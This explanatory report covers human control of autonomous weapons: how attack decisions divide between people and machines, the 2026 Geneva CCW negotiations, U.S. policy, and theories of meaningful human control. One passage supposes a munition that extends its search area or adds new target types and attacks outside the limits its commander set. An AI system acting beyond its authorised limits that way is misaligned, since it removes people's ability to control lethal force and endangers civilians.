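# Human control of autonomous weapons: which decisions a person must keep

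## Autonomous weapons and the decisions in an attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage (use force against) targets without an operator carrying out those steps. After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. A computer compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. The profile might be the radar echo of an incoming missile or the outline of a type of tank. When the readings match the profile, the weapon fires, or flies into the object and explodes. The person who launched it may not know in advance which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

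Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It also counts certain loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area and dive on what they find) and the rapid-firing guns that warships use to shoot down missiles. Automatic target recognition, the technology that lets a weapon find targets by itself, dates from the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017).

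Except for mines, militaries have mostly limited such weapons to narrow tasks. According to the ICRC, they are typically used to defend against missiles or to attack radars and warships, in places without civilians and under the watch of an operator who can step in. Some newer weapons do not fit that description. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find and strike targets where jamming blocks radio control, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

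An attack consists of many decisions, and a machine can make some of them and leave the rest to people. Whether a person controls a weapon therefore depends on which decisions that person makes.

### The sequence of decisions

People make four decisions before the weapon can attack anything. A commander sets the objective, such as opening a corridor for aircraft by destroying the air defences along it. Someone chooses the type of target, and someone sets the area in which the weapon may attack and how long it may go on. Finally, someone releases the weapon by launching it or switching it into the mode in which it can attack. The weapon's authorised limits are the target types, area, duration and number of attacks that a person sets before release. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American directive on these weapons, makes such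 limits a design requirement for U.S. forces. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get new input from an operator.

The risk that an autonomous weapon will strike a civilian object depends partly on the type of target it is set to attack. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but other objects are military only because of how they are being used, which can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same to a sensor in both cases, so a target profile that includes buses will eventually match one in civilian use, however good the sensor is.

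After a weapon's release, a person or machine must identify an object and then select it. Identifying an object means working out what it is, and selecting it means choosing it as the one to attack. A drone pilot may identify six tanks and select one. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that diplomats in Geneva spent much of one negotiating week on whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage" in their description of autonomous weapons. A later draft from their group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, included all three verbs (*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025).

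An officer who programs a weapon to attack a certain model of tank has chosen a type of target but has not selected a target. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is a class, and a weapon that picks objects from within a class is selecting the targets itself. The distinction is harder to apply when targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, it is doubtful that a person selected those tanks.

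The remaining decisions concern the strike itself. Somebody has to judge how much harm the attack is likely to cause to civilians, decide whether to fire, and then decide whether to abort, for as long as the weapon allows it. The last decision is whether to attack again. It should be treated separately because the first strike changes the scene. The crew may have climbed out with their hands up, or neighbours may have run in to help.

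### What four weapons leave to a person

The operator of a remotely piloted drone can make every decision about targets and force, which is why many military drones are not autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The operator watches video from the aircraft, decides what an object is and whether to strike it, and fires.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) uses Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, as its example of a short-range air defence system. The crew have only seconds to react to a missile skimming the sea, so they switch the gun to automatic mode when they expect an attack. From then on, its radar finds approaching objects, a computer checks their speed and course, and the gun aims and fires. The crew can stop the firing if they notice a mistake fast enough.

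The Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition from the early 1990s, uses the same division of labour for offensive attacks. Its crew chooses the kind of radar signal and the search area, then launches it. The munition circles until it picks up a matching signal, then dives on the transmitter. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the American definition. The word "arguably" seems overcautious, since no operator selects the radar it hits.

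With automatic terminal guidance, a weapon steers itself to a target that a person has chosen. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew it by hand, picked the target on a screen and gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could keep following the target even if the radio link failed. Neither the ICRC nor the U.S. Department of Defense considers a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. The Department adds a condition for homing missiles that lock on only after launch. Operators must use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If something else is in view, the missile may lock on to a target that the person did not choose.

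The table shows how decisions are usually divided for each kind of weapon. Individual models differ, most importantly in whether they have a radio link.

| Decision | Remotely piloted drone | Close-in gun in automatic mode | Anti-radar loitering munition | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the objective | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Choose the type of target | Person | Person, in advance | Person, before launch | Person |
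| 3. Set area and duration | Person | Person, through range settings and time in automatic mode | Person, before launch | Person |
| 4. Release the weapon | Person | Person, by switching the mode on | Person, by launching | Person |
| 5. Identify an object | Person, from video | Machine | Machine | Person, sometimes with software cues |
| 6. Select it | Person | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 7. Judge expected civilian harm | Person, looking at the scene | Person, before switching on | Person, before launch | Person, before the dive |
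| 8. Fire | Person | Machine | Machine | Person starts the dive, machine steers |
| 9. Abort | Person | Person, within seconds | Person if there is a link, otherwise nobody | Person, until the final dive or loss of the link |
| 10. Attack again | Person | Machine, until someone stops it | Does not arise: the munition destroys itself | Person, with another drone |

The first four rows are the same for every weapon in the table. The weapons differ in identification and selection, and the seventh row shows the consequence. No machine in the table judges civilian harm, so where a machine selects the target, a person must still make that judgement, but earlier and without seeing the target.

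### Approval, supervision with veto, and neither

People can take part in decisions about individual attacks in two ways. Under approval, which military writers often call having a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person says yes. Under supervision with veto, commonly called human on the loop, the attack proceeds unless a person stops it in time. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, overload or a jammed radio, the attack doesn't happen under approval but goes ahead under supervision with veto. The value of a veto therefore depends heavily on the veto window, the time between the moment a person can see what the weapon is about to do and the last moment at which it can be stopped.

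A weapon can also operate with neither. No operator then knows of an individual attack in advance, and human control consists of the authorised limits and the decision to release the weapon. A Harpy without a radio link works this way, and so does a mine.

The U.S. Department of Defense uses different terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to approval. An "operator-supervised" weapon lets its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Department counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further input. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive that contains these definitions, so they may change.

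The same weapon can run under any of these arrangements, and often the only difference is a setting or an order. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on every engagement, which is approval. Just Security reports both accounts, which come from the manufacturer. Both can be true because the drone can reportedly fly the whole mission by itself, and the user decides how much of that ability to switch on. This is presumably why the U.S. Department of Defense puts a weapon with both modes through the review for autonomous weapons. It is presumably also why the characterisation that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 depends on what a system "is capable of", according to the chair's explanation in an automatic United Nations transcript.

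If a weapon that normally waits for human approval loses contact with its operator, it must either abandon the attack or continue without approval, and its designers or users have to decide which beforehand. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, became notorious after UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes that and states that a human operator carries out its strikes.

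In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described present practice. But a weapon bought for one arrangement may well end up being used under the other.

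All this makes claims about particular weapons hard for outsiders to check. Watts and Bode warn in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions* that a weapon's published technical capabilities do not reveal the rules of engagement under which soldiers use it. A brochure can show that a drone is able to select targets without showing that anyone has let it do so.

### The rules an attacker must apply

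International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that matter for every attack. Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objects. They may not aim at civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting, or at soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the rule concerns expectations at the time of the decision, a later count of the dead does not settle whether an attack was lawful. The rule of precautions requires attackers to check the target as far as is feasible, choose the weapon and moment that will spare civilians most, warn civilians where possible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian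 or the expected harm excessive.

The rules apply to different decisions in an attack. Distinction governs the choice of target type and the identification and selection of each object. Proportionality governs the judgement of civilian harm. The duty to take precautions lasts from planning until the last moment when somebody can abort the attack, so planning matters more when nobody can recall the weapon.

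These duties bind people and states. An officer who launches a munition can break the law, as can the state that officer serves, but the munition cannot. The ICRC holds that the humans who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. The U.S. Department of Defense likewise requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. The ICRC concludes that before using a weapon that selects its own targets, the commander must assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

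### An invented example: twelve loitering munitions

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. A commander wants to destroy the air defences in a 10 km by 10 km square. A crew launches 12 loitering munitions, which search the square for 30 minutes. Their target profile covers air-defence vehicles. Every 3 minutes, each munition proposes a target by sending an image and a location to an operator. The attack can be stopped only in the first 15 seconds after the proposal.

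Each munition can make 10 proposals in half an hour, so the group can make 120, or one every 15 seconds on average. If the proposals arrive at even intervals, a single operator has the full 15 seconds for each before the next appears. In practice they would bunch, and two or three 15-second windows would run at once.

The total of 120 is a maximum, because a munition that attacks destroys itself and makes no more proposals. The number the operator sees depends on the arrangement and on the operator's answers. If, under approval, a proposal lapses after 15 seconds without a reply and the munition resumes its search, an operator who never answers will see all 120 proposals and no attack will take place. Under supervision with veto, the same operator will see 12 proposals, and all 12 munitions will have dived within about three and a quarter minutes. With neither arrangement, all 12 munitions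 will still attack at about the same pace, but no one will receive a proposal.

Under any of the three, the commander has work to do before launch. The munitions will cover 100 square kilometres, and a vehicle parked alone at launch may be beside a queue of cars 25 minutes later.

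## What "human control" requires in law, policy and theory

No treaty specifies how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. The closest to a shared standard is a report that diplomats adopted in Geneva in September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's parties agreed in 2013 to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts.

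The group decides by consensus, so its report is a non-binding text that Russia, the United States, China and the other parties were all willing to accept, or at least not block. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft for more than two years, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later versions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, shows where negotiations stood before their last year. A draft report followed in July 2026. The final session ran into the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although the official date of adoption is 4 September.

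### Which weapons the Geneva report covers

The report's definition covers a weapon and the technology operating alongside it if together they can identify, select and engage a target and cause death without a human operator stepping in. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the adoption that the designer's purpose and the weapon's main function do not matter. Delegations had proposed definitions based on those criteria, but the group had not taken them up. A drone that normally waits for an operator's approval therefore falls under the definition if it can also attack without that approval.

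The reference to death ended an argument about whether the definition should include the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will reports that New Zealand, Brazil, Norway and others had argued against including it, because the law of armed conflict does not distinguish between weapons that kill and weapons that only wound or destroy. The December draft kept the word but added that a weapon used only to damage objects still counted. Under the adopted wording, a weapon must be capable of killing. This requirement excludes few real weapons, since a munition built to destroy radars can also kill the people who operate them.

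In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different problem. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that merely helps, such as Sari's example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one machine finds an object, another confirms it and a third fires, the roles may change from one attack to the next, and nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. Sari suggests that states might then have to legally review sensors and software that are not weapons in themselves. The chair told delegations that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

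Another dispute concerned people who choose several targets at once. Under the definition, a weapon is still autonomous if a person has set only the characteristics of its potential targets, but not if people have chosen a "specific group of targets". Without further explanation, a state could call "all air-defence radars in this valley" a specific group and so exempt a weapon that attacks them. The chair recorded a narrower meaning, under which the people who plan or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class of objects and it selects which members to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon.

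The chair's explanation matches the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. But the chair gave it in a statement to the meeting, and governments may later argue about how much weight it carries. It also doesn't settle the case in which the tanks scatter before the drone swarm arrives.

### Why "control" moved in front of "human judgement"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the adopted report uses "control and human judgement". Delegations spent much of the final week on the change because, in the new order, "human" modifies only "judgement".

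The arguments appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript and not an official record. Israel objected to the old phrase because readers might think someone has to control the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission, set the limits and switch the weapon on. Britain supported the new order for another reason. Armed forces control weapons in many ways, including technical limits and rules on who may use the equipment, and the British delegate described human mechanisms of control as only one part of this. On the British view, a human must judge what the law requires, and the controls then put that judgement into effect.

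Pakistan answered that people set all of those controls too. They draw the boundaries of the area, limit the duration and set the target profile, so a text that leaves out "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted judgement to come first, since a commander must work out what the law requires before imposing limits. China also backed the earlier word order, although it regards judgement as a part of control. Sri Lanka was worried about trials, because courts convict people of war crimes on the basis of what they knew and intended. If control becomes a technical exercise, it is harder to hold a commander responsible for a software failure.

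Some states already saw the old phrase as a concession. Norway called it a major one, and Belgium recalled that it had originally asked for "meaningful human control". In its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to link "human" to both nouns. Norway, Belgium and Bulgaria would still accept the new order if the rest of the passage made the human role clear.

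In the next sentence of the chair's version, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. Israel thought this might require a human decision for each use, whereas it reads the law as prescribing a result and leaving the decision process open. Norway and Pakistan feared that a single decision before launch would be enough. Pakistan's delegate described a state that concludes in good faith that a weapon will behave lawfully. Under the chair's sentence, that state would have met its obligation regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

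Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that incoming threats give an air-defence system only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway argued that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control. Norway's rule is sensible for a munition that searches for half an hour, because the facts on the ground can change during the search, but it is of little use for a close-in gun that fires within seconds.

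The ICRC took a position between the two camps. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. For example, a crew could control the effects of a munition that nobody can recall by confining it to a stretch of empty sea.

The adopted report keeps the idea that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, as Italy noted a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France took the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over these systems. If France is right, the report rules out the idea of a machine controlling itself, which was Pakistan's first worry. The report does not require continuous supervision. Before the adoption, Turkey said it would not read the passage as requiring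 direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, or as creating any legal standard beyond existing IHL.

### The measures that make up control

The December draft also listed practical measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. These measures determine how much a commander has to do. The table lists them alongside the main developments of 2026.

| December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
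|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics | The United States called a responsible chain of command always necessary. The adopted report omits ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch. |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | China wanted to keep only the target types. The United States wanted to mention adjusting the time and place of an attack as well as restricting them. |
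| A limit on the number of attacks | The chair's suggested wording dropped it. Denmark approved, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon without human intervention | The United States, China and Israel objected. France later listed such limits among the elements missing from the adopted report. |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | The United States proposed requiring this only where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. |
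| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The ICRC asked states to add a stricter limit, to objects that are military by nature. |
| Attention to all these rules in design, development and use | The adopted report omits design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. |

The clause on mission parameters is probably the most serious loss. The December draft would have required human intervention before any significant change to those parameters, including changes from machine learning during the mission. Without that rule, a munition that finds nothing in one valley might extend its search to the next, or add a new kind of vehicle to its target profile, and then attack outside the limits its commander set before launch.

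States had serious objections to the clause. Israel pointed out that a system can lawfully update itself within limits people set beforehand, and wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. China feared that the clause would amount to constant human control. Belgium wanted to tighten the clause, which as drafted let any human approve a change, even a manufacturer's employee with no part in the operation. Turkey was still explaining how it understood the clause on the last afternoon, but the following week France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements, so the clause seems to have been dropped in the final hours.

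Norway defended the limit on the number of attacks on practical grounds. If a weapon needs fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements, a person has to look again before it continues. The chair's alternative used the broader phrase "scale of operation". Norway agreed that this covered the number of attacks, but thought it gave commanders less guidance.

States also disagreed about whether the measures were duties or examples. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon and argued that this would hardly be onerous, since the list sets no maximum area or duration. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel wanted the list introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". The chair proposed an opening sentence that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called this "quite clever", but it leaves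 unclear whether an officer must set a time limit.

The American delegation was more definite, describing three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the attack's expected effects (including civilian deaths), and steps to limit civilian harm. It said that intervening in the weapon's operation and neutralising it afterwards would depend on what is feasible. The United States even asked for stronger language where the draft provided that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects. Its delegate objected that the ability alone does not satisfy the law, and that people must actually limit the effects as far as the law requires.

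Later drafts dropped other provisions. The December draft included a provision against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September, the chair said he had removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lacks the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

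Part of the idea remains in the chair's summary of the adopted report, which mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is separate from reliability, since a commander may understand that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in five.

Accounts differ on how far the report narrowed the law it cites. Human Rights Watch says it now refers only to IHL, not to all international law. The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had proposed. Norway had said during the debate that such wording would also cover human rights law, to the extent that it applies in war.

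### Whether the standard should become law

The group sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026, and recommended that the parties consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work continues. Neither recommendation commits anyone to a treaty, and the report leaves open whether any future instrument would have legal force.

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states that support negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them are among the 128 parties to the CCW, which is a majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations there.

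Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations. Panama doubted the value of keeping a group that would repeat the debates of the past ten years, and proposed limiting its meetings to five days if it continued.

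Russia sees no convincing reason for new prohibitions or restrictions. It calls human control important for compliance with the law but wants each state to decide on the "forms and methods" of that control. It also argues that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm in war. Turkey does not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on precautions in attack. It stated that the word "must" in the report reflects only each state's existing obligations.

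China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few would qualify. Among other things, nobody could stop such a weapon once it had started, and it would learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In September 2026 China called human control a core element but objected to detailed limits on duration and area. It wants any new mandate to rest on consensus. Britain likewise asked for a mandate with broad support, without committing itself to a treaty. The United States proposed several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also favoured more discussion, and France was open to negotiations but willing to accept less.

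The legal disagreement behind these positions is fairly narrow. Denmark and Australia, which both accepted the new wording on control, do not regard human control as a separate rule of IHL. Denmark says that complying with the existing rules always requires some human involvement in the use of an autonomous weapon. Israel adds that those rules are sufficient. Supporters of a treaty mostly accept that the existing law applies and want to spell out what it requires of the user. Belgium argued that merely restating IHL would add little.

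If a binding list of measures included a time limit, inspectors or allies could check that a weapon has one before anybody fires it, whereas they can usually judge distinction and proportionality only by examining an attack. But a uniform rule could suit some weapons badly. Singapore's air-defence example shows that requiring a person to be able to intervene at every moment could rule out weapons that few states would give up. This supports writing different rules for different uses more strongly than it supports writing no rules.

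### The American directive and a supplier's contract

The U.S. Department of Defense set its own standard long before the Geneva report. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no minimum. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. An operator does not have to steer the weapon or approve each target.

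The directive is stricter about procedure. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. So an official who wants to buy an autonomous munition must persuade several senior people that a commander can use it responsibly. But the directive gives outsiders no standard for deciding whether a particular attack involved too little human judgement. The three measures that the American delegation in Geneva called always necessary come closer to providing one. The White House review could change both the phrase and the procedure.

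A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer whose models the Pentagon was using, refused to drop two restrictions on military use, one of which barred using the models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use them within the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

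Such a contract clause can be firmer than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it can name a forbidden use. But it binds only one buyer and one seller, and the buyer can turn to another supplier. It also does not settle who chooses the targets and who can abort an attack when the military uses someone else's software.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase Belgium had wanted, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the British government said that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this meant little unless the government explained what such control consisted of, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

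The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only nominal. Suppose an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon has found. The operator approves every attack without exercising any judgement about it. In a memorandum later in 2013, Article 36 proposed three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

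These requirements are much more concrete than the American phrase, but they depend heavily on what counts as an individual attack. If each strike is an attack, a person needs information about each object, and a weapon that selects its own targets fails the requirements almost by definition. If a commander's launch of twelve munitions is a single attack, the person needs information about the area and the likely targets in general, and many autonomous weapons could meet the requirements.

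The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on theories of moral responsibility, which explain when an action belongs to a person so that others can fairly praise or blame them for it. Their account requires a system to meet two conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. One way to test this is to ask whether the weapon's behaviour would change appropriately if the facts changed. If soldiers climb out of a tank and surrender, for example, their surrender is a decisive reason not to fire on them. The system tracks that reason if it would hold its fire, whether because an operator intervenes or because the software recognises the surrender.

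The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible. A commander who received a weapon with no explanation of its error rates does not meet this condition, nor does an engineer who knows the error rates but does not know how the army will use the weapon.

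Tracking does not require an operator at a screen. A tired operator who approves everything might track the relevant reasons worse than a weapon that reliably breaks off its attack whenever it detects a civilian vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this a strength, because their account applies to the whole system of people, machines and institutions and does not assume that a person close to the trigger is in control.

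Tracking is also the hardest part of the account to use as a rule, because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them. No weapon responds to every reason. A rifle bullet responds to none after it leaves the barrel, yet few people would conclude that the soldier lacks control over it, presumably because so little can change before it lands. A standard based on tracking therefore has to consider how long the weapon acts on an earlier decision. Ireland and others raised the same concern in Geneva about long gaps between a human judgement and the weapon's effects.

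The word "meaningful" has lost support in diplomacy. The December draft's call for judgement and control does not use it, and an event on 1 September 2026 that UNODA lists alongside the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. But the draft still covered much of what Article 36 had asked for in its three requirements from 2013, including understandable interfaces, training in a weapon's limitations and individual accountability. It did not require a person to approve each strike.

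### An anti-radar munition under each standard

A hypothetical case shows where the standards differ. A crew launches a Harpy-type munition that has no radio link. It searches an area for a certain type of military radar for up to 30 minutes and destroys itself if it finds none. Ten minutes after launch, a truck carrying such a radar drives into a hospital courtyard and begins transmitting. The crew members do not know this, and could not recall the munition even if they knew.

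The munition is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition because the crew chose a class of radar, not a specific group of targets.

The munition would still satisfy most of the measures in the December draft. The crew has fixed the type of target, the area and the duration, and the munition can attack only once and cannot rewrite its own instructions. The draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism, so a self-destruct mechanism could suffice without a radio link. The munition could also pass the chair's proposed test if the commander had reasonably concluded before launch that the expected effects would be lawful.

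Ireland's proposal would lead to a different answer, because nobody can act on a new judgement once the munition is in the air, so the crew has not kept the required capacity "throughout the operation of the system". Norway's version specifically mentioned reassessment when circumstances change. The American approach requires cancelling an attack only when that is feasible, and here it is impossible. Before launch, the commander would still have to assess the expected effects and take steps to limit civilian harm. With hospitals in the search area, that might mean choosing a smaller area or another weapon.

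For Article 36, the answer depends on what counts as the attack. The crew took a positive action when it launched the weapon, but it had no information about the truck in the courtyard. If the strike on the truck is an individual attack, the crew did not have meaningful control over it.

The munition does badly on tracking because it responds to only one relevant reason, the presence of a military radar, and would behave the same way if the radar were in a desert. Tracing is easier to satisfy, because a well-trained commander can understand how the munition behaves and accept responsibility for the launch. The commander would then be answerable for a strike that, on this account, nobody meaningfully controlled.

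Existing law may be less permissive than the American approach suggests. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and picking out the particular object. The crew can do much of this work in advance by studying how reliably the sensor recognises the signal and establishing that a radar of this type is a military objective. But it cannot pick out the truck in advance, because at launch the truck is one of many radars the munition might find. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object and so cannot be fully met when someone activates the weapon.

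If Sari is right, a commander who launches such a munition leaves part of the verification to a machine. That alone does not make the launch unlawful, since the law requires attackers to do what is feasible, but it does make the authorised limits more important. If the search had been limited to five minutes instead of thirty, the munition would have destroyed itself before the truck reached the hospital.

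## Which decisions should stay with a person

When the commander in the hospital example launched the munition, the judgement behind the launch may have been sound. Ten minutes later it was out of date. The main legal argument for keeping certain decisions with people starts from this problem and has four steps:

1. IHL places its duties on people, so a person must determine whether an attack is lawful.
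2. Proportionality and precautions depend on facts that change, such as who is near the target.
3. A judgement made at release can therefore be wrong by the time the weapon strikes.
4. So a person must either judge close enough to the attack for the facts to hold, or limit the weapon so tightly that the earlier judgement stays valid.

### How well the legal argument holds

Few states dispute that the duties bind people. Additional Protocol I addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC points out that a state is an abstract entity that can obey the law only through human decisions. The Geneva expert group wrote in 2023 that control is needed to comply with the law. But a machine may still do technical work, such as measuring a radar signal, if a person has judged the process good enough for that particular attack. So the fact that people bear the duties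 does not show that a person has to choose each target.

A proportionality judgement weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the facts behind both can change. Civilian harm includes indirect harm that the attacker can foresee, such as harm to patients whose hospital loses power. The military advantage of destroying an air-defence radar is large before an air raid and perhaps very small once the aircraft have returned.

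Attackers may sometimes add up the military advantage of several strikes. The ICRC accepts this for munitions that target the radars of a single air-defence system, since every strike serves the same objective. If the strikes do not share an objective, the commander must weigh each one separately, although at launch nobody knows what the weapon will hit or where.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, because if the attack began only when the weapon found a target, no person would be there to make the assessments the law requires. The ICRC compares this with a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Under this reading, a person must still make the assessments, but at activation, when they know least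 about the strike.

The ICRC's position is that an attacker cannot avoid the duty to cancel unlawful attacks by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall, even though the law requires only what is feasible. If another weapon would have let someone intervene and so reduced the harm to civilians, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use that one. A self-destruct timer does not fulfil the duty by itself either. On this view, the crew in the hospital example would have to explain why it did not use a munition with a radio link.

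### Artillery, cruise missiles and mines

Soldiers judged attacks in advance long before autonomous weapons existed, and nobody thinks that all of those attacks were unlawful. The legal argument would be flawed if it implied that ordinary artillery was unlawful.

When a gun crew fires at a place, the shell usually lands within a minute or two. The crew cannot call it back if someone walks out of a cellar in that time. But the crew could find out what was there shortly before firing, so most of its judgement still holds when the shell lands.

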